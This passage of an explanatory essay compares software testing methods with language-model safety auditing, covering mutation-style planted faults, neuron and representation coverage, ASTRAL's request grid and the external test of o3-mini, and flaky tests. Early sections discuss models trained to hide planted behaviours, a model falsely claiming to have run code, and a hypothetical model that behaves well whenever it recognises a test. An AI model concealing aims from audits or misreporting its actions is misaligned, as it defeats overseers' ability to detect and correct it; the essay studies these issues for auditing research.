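The method also separated all seven of the AuditBench models that had passed the check from ordinary Qwen3-14B. The researchers did not try it on the other six, so the detection rate for the original 13 could be anywhere from 54% to 100%. To use the method, an auditor has to suspect a particular kind of behaviour in advance and supply examples of it.

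### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Suppose an audit catches 75% of the behaviours planted in a model and also finds six unplanted problems. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the model has about eight unplanted problems and the audit has missed about two. Software testers have used planted faults to make such estimates since the 1970s. *Fault-Based Testing* calls the necessary assumptions "troubling" and advises against relying heavily on the result, though it considers an estimate with known weaknesses better than a guess.

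Testing researchers have argued for decades about whether mutants resemble real faults. Andrews, Briand and Labiche found in 2005 that mutants were about as hard to detect as real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder. In 2014 Just and colleagues found that the mutation score was a useful guide to how well tests detect real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues objected in 2018 that larger test sets both kill more mutants and find more real faults. When they compared test sets of the same size, mutation score correlated only weakly with real fault detection, although the sets with the highest scores still found more real faults than randomly chosen ones.

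The answer also depends on how people make the mutants. Kiele and colleagues cite research in which mutants written by language models were 1.8 times as good at detecting real faults as those made by fixed rules. In their own experiment, they showed language models the existing tests for short Python programs and asked for a fault that those tests would miss. On two collections of programs, 88% and 79% of the resulting mutants passed the existing tests but failed a larger set, compared with 4% and 6% for a rule-based tool.

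Training a model not to confess similarly produces a fault designed to escape detection. This could make planted behaviours harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training. But they could also be easier to find, because planting them takes only brief training on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small part of the model in ways that researchers can readily interpret, whereas behaviours that emerge during ordinary training may be more diffuse. They do not know which of their training methods produces models most like future ones with real hidden problems, and recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of model.

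Software researchers could study the question directly because programming projects keep records of real faults and their repairs. Kane and colleagues began to do this for language models, on a small scale, by trying their method on two behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not.

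When the researchers trained Qwen on examples of false claims about running code, adjusting 5% of the trainable parameters produced 64% of the effect of adjusting them all. Adjusting the same share produced none of the effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in Qwen. Gemma also needed fewer adjusted parameters to learn to express distress than to learn two unrelated habits, answering in Greek and mentioning birds. The method therefore works on at least some natural behaviours, but the experiment does not show whether the tools that did best in *AuditBench* would also do best on natural behaviours.

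There is less reason to expect the coupling effect to hold for language models than for programs. In a program, a test that catches one part of a complex fault will often reveal the whole fault, unless another part masks it. A language model with a broad hidden aim might behave well whenever it recognised a test, which would mask every sign of the aim. An audit's success at finding flattery or invented citations is therefore weak evidence that it would find such an aim.

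## Coverage of a model's internal activity

Measuring a set of tests by coverage takes less work than mutation testing, since the tester only has to record how much of the program the tests run. Many programmers use coverage as an adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding when a set of tests is thorough enough, for example when it has run 80% of the code. For language models, testing researchers have instead tried to measure coverage of the model's internal activity, which changes from one request to the next.

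### Coverage of a five-line program

This program sets the price of a cinema ticket:

```
read age
price = 10
if age < 12:
    price = 5
print price
```

Suppose a program's specification gives half price to children aged 12 and under. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that the tests produce, and this program has one decision with two outcomes.

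| Ages tested | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 50% | Pass |
| 8 | 100% | 50% | Pass |
| 8 and 40 | 100% | 100% | Both pass |

If a tester has tried only age 40, coverage shows that no test has run the fourth line. That line could set the price to 500 and the test would still pass. Full coverage doesn't show that the program is correct. With ages 8 and 40, both measures reach 100% and both tests pass, but a 12-year-old still pays 10 instead of 5. Both tests ran the faulty third line, but neither used age 12, the only age at which the mistake changes the price. Coverage can also reach 100% when code is missing, for example if pensioners should pay half price too but the program has no line for them.

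In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) measured how closely a test suite's coverage correlates with its ability to find faults. From the developers' own tests for five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines, they drew 31,000 random sets in fixed sizes of 3, 10, 30, 100 and upwards. When sets of all sizes were compared together, those with higher coverage detected noticeably more mutants. Among sets of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate, so size explained much of the overall pattern, as Papadakis and colleagues later found for mutation scores. Stricter kinds of coverage did not predict effectiveness any better. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps to find under-tested parts of a program but is a poor target.

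The study treated a mutant as equivalent if the developers' full set of tests missed it, which excluded 35% of the mutants in one program. It therefore measured how well smaller sets catch faults that the existing tests can already catch. Holmes later joined Chen, Gopinath and others in arguing against holding size fixed, as the study had done (*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, 2020). Developers normally raise coverage by adding tests, and large sets with low coverage hardly occur in practice. They contrast the study's result with that of another 2014 study, of 250 Java projects, in which statement coverage correlated strongly with the share of mutants killed and size did not improve the prediction. Coverage may therefore be a better guide than Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest, but it would still miss the fault in the ticket program.

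### Neuron coverage and its critics

Ordinary code coverage reveals little about a neural network, because much the same code runs whatever the input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a substitute called neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the network's small calculating units, and its output for a given input is its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a threshold:

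NC = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose activation rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. Activations are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each layer. If the tests push four of six neurons above the threshold, coverage is 67%. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the measure as a version of statement coverage.

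In the DeepXplore experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three networks. DeepXplore also altered images to raise coverage and kept those for which similar networks gave different outputs, so each network served as a pseudo-oracle for the others.

However, the score depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured it for eight networks that classify images or steer cars. The original images covered an average of 86% of neurons with a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly every neuron, and reports that testers can still find unusual behaviour after coverage reaches 100%.

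Other researchers doubted that neuron coverage was closely related to finding faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the apparent successes of high coverage probably came from the deliberate search for inputs that fool a network. Harel-Canada and colleagues built 2,095 test sets by altering images slightly, aiming both to make the networks err and to raise coverage. For each combination of eight networks, two search methods and four thresholds, they looked for a correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network.

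Of the 64 combinations, only two gave a strong positive correlation, and both came from the same network and search method. Another 33 gave a negative correlation, and eight gave none. As the researchers put more weight on coverage, the average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35%. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural-looking images. The researchers warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they don't call it useless.

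*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on tests generated to raise coverage, and that the networks' quality did not rise with coverage. The retraining study is *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020).

### Why a neuron is not a branch

When a branch in the ticket program is uncovered, the tester can use its condition to choose an input, any age under 12, and look up the correct price in the specification. But when a neuron never passes 0.5, the tester usually cannot tell what kind of input would activate it, and no requirement specifies what the network should do when it is active.

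An ordinary network calculates every neuron's output for every input, so even an uncovered neuron has been run, unlike an uncovered line of code. If the threshold for coverage is 0.5, an activation of 0.4 does not count as covered, but it can affect the result just as one of 0.6 can. Neuron coverage therefore cannot show that tests never exercised a particular part of the network, which is the one certain conclusion code coverage supports about a program.

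Some researchers have tried to measure coverage without thresholds. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines one such measure, NLC, which is based on how much activations vary across the tests. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its activations. Unlike code coverage, it can fall when tests are added. For example, two tests with activations of 10 and −10 score 100, but adding two more with activations of 5 and −5 lowers the score to 62.5.

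NLC's designers proposed updating the score only when it rises, but then the order of the tests matters. The final score is 62.5 if the tests with activations of 5 and −5 come first, and 100 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. Thresholds avoid these problems only because someone has chosen where to set them. Kim and colleagues see the underlying difficulty as a neural network's lack of discrete units like statements and branches.

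### Existing criteria applied to language models

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) built directly on the earlier coverage papers and tried the existing criteria on four open language models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. They presented the work in 2025 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Coverage is therefore an idea from software testing that has been applied to language models, although testing researchers were the ones who applied it.

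Many of the criteria turned out to be impractical:

| What the criterion measures | Computable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons pass a threshold or rank among the most active | Yes | Needs only the activations produced by the tests |
| How many clusters the activations form | Yes | Needs only the activations produced by the tests |
| How activations vary (NLC) | Yes | Works if testers leave out its optional use of training data |
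| How much of each neuron's normal range the tests reach | No | Needs that range over all the training data |
| How surprising a test is | No | Needs a comparison with all the training data |
| Decision paths or causal links between neurons | No | Relies on methods designed for small networks |

Storing the internal states for 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes, or about 650 megabytes per query. The researchers estimated that these queries amounted to 0.0002% of the training data. At the same rate, storing the states for all the training data would take about 2.6 million terabytes.

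For the criteria they could compute, Zhou and colleagues started with 1,500 ordinary requests, then added either 500 paraphrases of those requests or 500 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get round a model's refusals. Under a good criterion, coverage should rise little for the paraphrases and a lot for the jailbreak prompts. The table shows the average increases in coverage in the models' attention layers, where a model relates each token to earlier ones.

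| Criterion | Paraphrases added | Jailbreak prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Neurons that ranked in a layer's top ten | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| Distinct patterns of most active neurons | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Clusters of activations | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 44.0% |

The pattern criterion measures little more than the number of requests. Adding 500 requests to 1,500 is an increase of 33%, so almost every request produced a new pattern, whether or not it was a paraphrase. The researchers considered neuron coverage and the top-ten criterion the most effective, partly because they gave similar results across models. But adding the jailbreak prompts raised neuron coverage by only 3% in the models' other main type of layer.

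The rise may also have little to do with safety. Two of the four models had no safety training, yet the jailbreak prompts still raised neuron coverage in their attention layers by 8% and 24%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such prompts often contain unusual templates and instructions. If coverage rises with unusual text, it will rise with these prompts whether or not the model would otherwise refuse them.

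### Detecting an attack and judging a set of tests

Zhou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to distinguish ordinary requests from jailbreak prompts. Its only input was the number of active neurons in each block of the language model. Its accuracy averaged 93.61% across three models and ranged from 77% to 100% on individual datasets. The evaluation included kinds of jailbreak prompt that were not in the classifier's training data.

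This is a good result for detection, but it does not show that the method can measure whether a test set is adequate. A detector classifies a single request as an attack or not, whereas an adequacy criterion measures whether a set of tests leaves out anything important. An excellent detector would flag all 10,000 rewordings of one jailbreak prompt without indicating that the set lacked other kinds of attack. The classifier also does not use coverage in the strict sense, because it counts active neurons for each request separately instead of combining the neurons activated by a whole set of tests.

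Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to measuring adequacy, because it measures what a request adds to an existing set. They marked a request as redundant if it raised coverage by less than the average paraphrase did. This rule separated 500 paraphrases from 500 jailbreak prompts with 84% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model. A tester could use it to discard repetitive requests, but could apply it only to requests that someone has already written.

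### How RACC measures coverage

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to measure only the internal activity that concerns safety. The name stands for "representation-aware coverage criteria", and the method has five steps:

1. Choose 100 harmful prompts, balanced across the categories of harm that the tests should cover. These are the calibration prompts.
2. Run them through the model and record its hidden state for each one, which is a long list of numbers taken from a middle layer.
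3. Find the directions along which these hidden states differ most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis, and keep the first 64.
4. Give each prompt in the set of tests a score along each direction.
5. Count the directions on which at least one prompt scores above a threshold.

The score of prompt x along direction j is:

f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the hidden state for the prompt, μ is the average hidden state of the calibration prompts, and v_j is the direction. The score measures how far the prompt lies from the average along that direction. The simplest of the six RACC criteria is then:

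SFC = |{j : f_j(x) > ε for some x in T}| / n

T is the set of tests, n is the number of directions, and the threshold ε is 5. This criterion is neuron coverage with 64 directions in place of neurons. In one of the paper's examples, a request for a tutorial on manipulating stock prices passed the threshold on 14 directions, so a test set containing only that request would have 22% coverage. The other criteria count, for example, the pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together, or the clusters of calibration prompts that the tests reach. Wei and colleagues repeat the calculation for four layers and average the results.

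Some directions correspond to recognisable subjects, such as harassment, weapons and self-harm. The prompts that scored highest on the first direction were about deception. But because every calibration prompt is harmful, the directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another rather than how they differ from harmless ones. The prompt that added most to the coverage of pairs was a harmless-looking question about how the assistant protects user data from hackers.

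RACC requires access to a model's hidden states, so the developer could use it, but outside evaluators who can reach the model only through a chat window or programming interface cannot.

### What RACC rewards

Wei and colleagues set out three design principles for coverage. Paraphrases of prompts already in the set should not raise coverage, nor should invalid prompts, such as harmless requests. Prompts that draw out harmful responses should raise it.

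They tested these principles on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, using prompts from SORRY-Bench and from OR-Bench, another collection of harmful requests. They started with a plain set of harmful prompts and added the same number of prompts of each kind. The table gives the average increase in coverage across the six RACC criteria and across five older neuron-level criteria.

| Prompts added | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neuron-level, SORRY-Bench | RACC, OR-Bench | Neuron-level, OR-Bench |
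|---|---|---|---|---|
| More plain harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Paraphrases | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreak prompts | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

RACC performs best on harmless prompts, which barely raise its score but raise the neuron-level average more than anything else does. Plain neuron coverage contributes almost nothing to that average because the starting set already activated 99% to 100% of the neurons.

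RACC coverage also rises as prompts become more varied. Sets of 100 prompts scored 21% higher when drawn from five categories of harm than when drawn from two, and 52% higher when drawn from ten. The neuron-level average hardly changed. In another experiment, half of the available prompts were paraphrases or harmless requests, and the researchers used each kind of coverage to choose which prompts to run first. In the first half of the SORRY-Bench selection, 70% of the prompts chosen using RACC were useful, compared with 25% of those chosen using neuron-level coverage. Testers could therefore use RACC to filter paraphrases and harmless requests out of a large collection of prompts.

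There is weaker evidence that successful jailbreak prompts raise RACC coverage more than plain harmful prompts do. They raised it somewhat more in the main experiment. But when Wei and colleagues varied the settings of each criterion on one model, Vicuna, successful jailbreak prompts added less coverage in 29 of 36 combinations of criterion, setting and benchmark, and more in only four. The paper nevertheless describes their advantage as consistent for several of the criteria.

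### Whether known attacks can reveal unknown gaps

A coverage criterion does not need to favour tests that find faults. In the ticket program, a test with age 12 exposes the fault but adds no coverage beyond that of ages 8 and 40. Kim and colleagues also distinguish coverage from finding faults in image networks, and warn against judging a criterion by whether it ranks sets of tests in an order that researchers chose beforehand. Wei and colleagues judge RACC in much this way. A tester who knows which jailbreak prompts succeed must already have run them and judged the responses, and could count the successes instead of measuring coverage.

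A coverage criterion is more valuable if it reveals what nobody has thought to test. Branch coverage can do this because the branches come from the program's code, including any that testers forgot. RACC takes its directions from 100 calibration prompts that someone has already collected, so its score may not reveal a kind of harm that both those prompts and the tests omit.

In one RACC experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated the method on two categories of harm and then compared sets of 100 prompts. Coverage was 10% lower when only one of a set's two categories matched the calibration prompts, and 25% lower when neither did. They reasonably take this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. But it also means that a test set exploring harms outside the calibration categories can score lower than one that stays within them.

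RACC can still reveal gaps among known kinds of requests, such as a direction that appears in the calibration prompts but in none of the tests. Testers could find some of these gaps without examining the model's internal activity, by counting the requests of each kind.

Planting faults in a model would test more directly whether coverage reveals unknown gaps. Researchers could train copies of a model to stop refusing requests on one subject, and leave that subject out of the calibration prompts. They could then check whether test sets with higher coverage find the weakness more often than other test sets of the same size. Kim and colleagues recommend evaluating coverage criteria against real or artificial faults, but Wei and colleagues used only benchmark prompts and existing models.

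## Coverage of the kinds of request a model receives

Evaluators who do not work for a model's developer usually cannot record the model's internal activity, but they can count the kinds of request they have tried. Testing researchers call this black-box testing because it does not require seeing inside the system. It has led to one of the few documented collaborations between testing researchers and a leading AI laboratory.

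### Classes and boundaries

In black-box testing, the tester divides the possible inputs into equivalence classes, groups of inputs that the system should treat alike, and tries one or two from each. For example, if a cinema ticket program should give half price to children aged 12 and under, the obvious classes are ages up to 12 and ages from 13. Tests with ages 8 and 40 cover both classes but would miss a bug that charges 12-year-olds full price.

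Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if all its inputs succeed or all of them fail, so that one test of the class is enough. The class of ages up to 12 is not homogeneous, because age 12 fails and the others pass. They prove that one test per class would show whether a program is correct if all the inputs in each class had the same correct output and the same actual output. But the tester would already have to know where the program goes wrong to define those classes.

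Testers therefore focus on boundaries. *DSpec2Test* (2026), which presents a tool that generates tests from formal specifications, notes that off-by-one errors often occur at the edges of classes. For the ticket program, the edges are 12 and 13, and the test with age 12 exposes the fault.

Boundary tests use inputs close to a limit, such as ages just above and below an age limit. Requests in ordinary language have no order that would identify such inputs, so the closest equivalent is a request that resembles a harmful one but deserves an answer, like the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest collection.

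### Covering pairs instead of full combinations

Some failures appear only when two or more conditions occur together. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give the example of software that has to run on two operating systems, two makes of processor and two network protocols. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values. Each of the four protocol entries in this table stands for one test:

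| Operating system | With an Intel processor | With an AMD processor |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | IPv4 | IPv6 |
| Linux | IPv6 | IPv4 |

This is pairwise testing, the simplest kind of combinatorial testing. Testers can also cover every combination of three or more values, but this takes more tests. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that the method assumes most failures involve only a few factors. Kuhn and colleagues report good evidence of this for ordinary software. In one web server, about 40% of failures depended on a single value, such as an overlong file name, and another 30% depended on a pair. Almost 90% depended on three values or fewer. NIST therefore says that, within reason, testing every combination of four to six values is "effectively exhaustive".

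### ASTRAL's grid

Testing researchers at Mondragon University and the University of Seville applied these ideas to harmful requests. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, describe each request by three factors:

| Factor | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 6 | Slang, technical terms, role-play, misspellings |
| Persuasion | 5 | Citing an expert, presenting a false fact, logical argument |
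| Topic | 14 | Animal abuse, self-harm, privacy violation, terrorism |

Together these make 6 × 5 × 14 = 420 cells, and three tests per cell make 1,260 tests. GPT-3.5 writes requests with each cell's features, using examples of each style and form of persuasion, 20 requests per topic that have already drawn unsafe responses, and access to recent news. The model under test responds, and GPT-3.5 then judges the responses. The researchers call the grid a coverage criterion and suggest combinatorial testing as a way to shrink it, so the idea clearly comes from software testing, although testing researchers were again the ones who transferred it.

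They ran the full grid, but only 84 tests are needed to cover every pair of values. Fewer would not be enough, because there are 14 × 6 = 84 pairs of topic and style, and each test can include only one of them. To cover the other pairs with the same 84 tests, the tester numbers the topics and styles, tries each topic with each style once, and chooses the form of persuasion from the remainder when topic number plus style number is divided by 5. Every topic and every style is then tested with all five forms of persuasion.

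Running only 84 tests leaves 336 of the 420 combinations of topic, style and persuasion untested. If a model fails on just one combination, the tests have a one in five chance of including it. With three factors, covering every triple requires running all 420 tests.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured this kind of loss in models that answer questions about images. They distorted the image and the question together in 400 ways, varying the type and strength of each distortion. Some questions passed under every distortion on its own but failed under at least one combination. For two Qwen models, 25 tests that covered every pair of values exposed only 53% to 57% of these questions. Trying the strongest distortions first exposed 65% to 68% with the same number of tests. Blurred photographs and misspelled questions are very different from harmful requests, but the result is a reason not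 to assume that failures in language models mostly come from pairs.

### The test of o3-mini before its release

In January 2025 OpenAI gave the ASTRAL team early access to a test version of o3-mini, a model that newer ones have long since overtaken. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, report the results of 10,080 tests, or 24 per cell:

| Outcome | Number of requests |
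|---|---|
| Stopped by a policy filter | 4,491 |
| Reached the model, response judged safe | 5,438 |
| Reached the model, response judged unsafe | 122 |
| Reached the model, judge uncertain | 29 |

The researchers read the responses in the last two groups. They confirmed 79 of the 122 flagged responses as unsafe, and 8 of the 29 uncertain ones, for a total of 87. About a third of the flags were false alarms.

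Nobody read the 5,438 responses that the judge labeled safe, so 87 is the minimum number of unsafe responses. In the original ASTRAL study, the judge missed about 9% of unsafe responses. That rate would mean about nine more here, but the team measured it on another model's responses. If 1% of the unread responses were unsafe, they would add 54 to the total, an increase of more than half. Finding nothing unsafe in a random sample of 300 would have ruled out a rate much above 1%.

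The 87 failures are 0.9% of all requests, which is the failure rate for the model and filter together, and 1.6% of the 5,589 requests that the filter let through to the model. Neither rate shows how the model would have responded to the blocked requests, which were probably the most plainly harmful. Arrieta and colleagues did not know whether the released version would have the same filter, and advised OpenAI to rerun the blocked requests if it did not.

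The filter also left the grid unbalanced. On average, only 13 of the 24 requests in each cell reached the model, and some cells may have had far fewer. For example, the team confirmed no failures in 720 requests about self-harm. OpenAI's usage policy forbids using its service for self-harm, so that result may be largely due to the filter.

Of the 87 confirmed failures, 33 were about politics. Many of the new political requests mentioned Donald Trump's pardons of people involved in the attack on the US Capitol, which were then in the news. Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that culture can affect which responses reviewers judge to be failures. They worked in Spain, where people generally view civilian gun ownership with suspicion, and had to classify a response that argued in favour of it. American reviewers might have confirmed a different number of failures.

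### Later uses and comparisons

The same team ran 1,260 of these requests on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) report that 12% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 1.2% for o3-mini. But the filter stopped 565 of the requests before they reached o3-mini, and DeepSeek-R1 had no filter. Among the 695 requests that reached o3-mini, the rate was 2.2%. A fairer comparison would use only DeepSeek-R1's responses to those 695 requests. By June 2025 Ugarte and colleagues were also testing the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3.

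None of these results shows that the grid itself helps to find failures. In the original study, ASTRAL found nearly twice as many unsafe responses as the same number of requests drawn from BeaverTails, a large collection of prompts. But the BeaverTails sample was also balanced across the 14 topics, and ASTRAL could learn from requests that had already worked. The form of persuasion made little difference overall. Without that factor, the grid would have 84 cells, and the same 1,260 tests would allow 15 per cell.

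*STELLAR*, by researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, compares the methods more directly, giving each one two hours on each of six models. ASTRAL found more failures than combinatorial testing and random combinations of features on only two models, and the researchers concluded that coverage offered "limited benefit". Their own tool starts with random combinations, then repeatedly mixes and alters the features of the requests that drew the worst responses. It found failures at, on average, 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative.

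ASTRAL also did poorly on breadth, which a grid is supposed to provide. The researchers grouped similar failures into clusters and counted how many clusters each method reached. ASTRAL reached fewer than random testing did on all six models, with 58% against 92% for Mistral 7B and 93% against 96% for GPT-5-Chat. The random method drew on more factors, including politeness and missing words, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the grid. The result suggests that the choice of factors may matter more than how thoroughly the tester combines them.

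### Whether requests in one cell behave alike

A few tests can represent a cell only if the model responds similarly to all the requests in it. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this under a stricter condition, that the requests have the same meaning. They took 370 harmful requests and wrote each in five ways: the standard English wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe response in the standard wording but an unsafe one in another.

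Chance does not seem to explain this. When the researchers sent the standard wording five times to two of the five models at temperature zero, no safe verdict became unsafe. Different requests failed in different wordings, rather than one wording being more dangerous overall. In 20 comparisons with the standard wording, only one showed a statistically significant rise in unsafe responses, and five showed a fall. On average, a single wording revealed only about 53% of the requests that failed in at least one wording.

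This is a good reason to vary the style of requests, as ASTRAL does, and not to rely on three tests per cell, since requests in a cell have much less in common than requests with the same meaning. If 10% of the possible requests in a cell would draw an unsafe response, three random tests would miss the problem 73% of the time. The 24 tests used on o3-mini would miss it 8% of the time, or 79% of the time if the true rate were 1%.

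The cells also do not form a partition in Hamlet and Taylor's strict sense, in which every input belongs to exactly one class. A question written in slang with spelling mistakes fits three of the six styles. A plain request with no attempt at persuasion, which must be very common in real use, fits no cell. The tool may also put a generated request in the wrong cell. One of the printed examples under child abuse asks for advice on avoiding abusive discipline, which a good model should give, so a safe response to it is not evidence that the model refuses to help with abuse.

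### Equal numbers in every cell

ASTRAL gives each topic the same number of tests, but users ask about some topics more often than others. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of benchmark requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate. In a collection of real conversations, requests about self-harm made up 0.05% of the total and requests about hate made up 0.14%. By this calculation, users would encounter the failures about hate about six times as often as those about self-harm, although the benchmark failure rate is only about twice as high.

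Equal numbers do not reflect severity either, because an insulting joke and workable instructions for a weapon each count as one failure. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of harm.

However, copying real use would be a poor way to look for rare failures. A random sample of 1,260 real conversations would contain, on average, less than one request about self-harm, whereas ASTRAL's grid contains 90. Hamlet and Taylor generally criticize dividing inputs into classes, but they consider it the only way to look for rare catastrophic failures. Using equal numbers of requests per category is therefore reasonable for finding failures, as long as nobody reads the overall percentage of failures as the rate users would experience.

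### Where the topics come from

Most safety benchmarks use a hazard taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm they cover. The lists vary widely in detail:

| Benchmark or exercise | Kinds of harm | Size |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 5 | 100 prompts |
| SafetyBench | 7 | 11,435 multiple-choice questions |
| BeaverTails | 14 | 333,963 prompts |
| SORRY-Bench | 45 | Several prompts for each kind |

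A large dataset or a long list of benchmarks can still leave gaps. Ugarte and colleagues found that only one of 839 drug-related entries in BeaverTails mentioned fentanyl, a leading cause of overdose deaths. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists nine benchmarks that test safety among several agents, but all nine use closed environments with restricted tools, and only two measure safety and usefulness together.

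The lists also mix different kinds of category. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a test of two models in ten languages and five categories. Four of the categories are subjects, such as privacy and violent crime, but the fifth covers resistance to jailbreaking, and jailbreaking is a way of asking. A jailbreak prompt about violent crime could therefore go in either category. ASTRAL avoids this problem by treating topic and manner as separate factors, which is an advantage of thinking in terms of combinations.

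Hazard taxonomies have the same logic as equivalence classes, but their content does not seem to come from software testing. According to *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026), many researchers derive their categories from regulation or theory, and others from databases of real incidents. For ASTRAL, testing researchers borrowed from safety work, taking their topics from BeaverTails and their styles and forms of persuasion from SORRY-Bench.

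### Gaps that a grid reveals

Publishing ASTRAL's grid lets other people see what is missing, even if the factors reflect only what its designers, and the safety researchers they borrowed from, happened to imagine. Its three lists include no choice of language and no long conversations. The paracetamol question from earlier has no obvious place either, because the topics concern harmful requests and content, not honest questions that receive dangerous answers. Such gaps would be much harder to spot in an unsorted collection of 300,000 prompts. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they examined documented their blind spots.

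Once someone notices a missing factor, combinatorial testing lets them add it with fewer extra tests. Testing in ten languages would increase ASTRAL's grid from 420 cells to 4,200, but the number of tests needed to cover every pair of factor values would rise only from 84 to 140.

Anyone can find a grid's empty cells by counting, but someone has to think of a missing factor to notice that it is missing. Hamlet and Taylor make much the same point about ordinary programs. If the right classes are the ones that expose unknown faults, the tester does not know those classes either. Incident databases can help because they record failures that a grid's designers may not have imagined, although only after those failures have happened.

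## Tests that pass and fail on the same input

A tester also has to decide how many times to send each request. Once is enough for the sorting program, which returns the same list every time, but a language model can refuse a request and then comply with it a minute later. Software testers have long experience with flaky tests, which pass and fail on the same input. They usually treat the variation as a nuisance to fix, but in safety testing an occasional failure may be what the tester is looking for.

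### Why ordinary tests become flaky

Suppose a program sells cinema seats online. One test books a seat and looks for a confirmation two seconds later, so it fails whenever the server takes longer. Another fails only if an earlier test has left a booking in the database they share. A third sends two orders for the last seat at the same moment and occasionally fails because the program sells the seat twice. The first two failures come from badly designed tests, but the third comes from a fault in the program that customers will eventually run into.

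*Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 651 articles and posts and found that common causes of flaky tests include timing, test order, simultaneous operations, randomness and network problems. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result and almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved 84% of the time.

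Developers usually respond in one of three ways. They can rerun the test, and Google let them mark a test as flaky so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. They can quarantine the test so that its failures don't block a release while someone investigates, though Micco warns that this can hide a real bug, such as the double-sold seat. Or they can fix the cause, for example by making the first test wait for the confirmation.

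### Why these remedies hide unsafe responses

If a model gives an unsafe response to a request 5% of the time, a tester using Google's three-in-a-row rule would see a failure about once in 8,000 sets of three runs (0.05³). The rule works for ordinary software because a real fault usually makes a test fail every time, but here it would hide almost every unsafe response.

Facebook's engineers trust a pass but treat a failure as "merely a hint to run the test again", according to *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020). They built this assumption into a flakiness score, which estimates how likely a test is to fail when it could have passed on the same code. By that definition, any unsafe response from a model that sometimes refuses would count as flakiness. A safety tester needs to do the opposite, counting a confirmed failure as a failure and treating a pass as a reason to run the test again.

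Quarantining tests with mixed results would do similar damage, because it would set aside requests that a model sometimes handles badly. Fixing the cause could mean setting the temperature to zero, which makes results steadier but also changes the system under test. If users receive responses sampled at a higher temperature, testing at zero gives little information about the rarer responses that some of them will get.

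### Where the variation comes from

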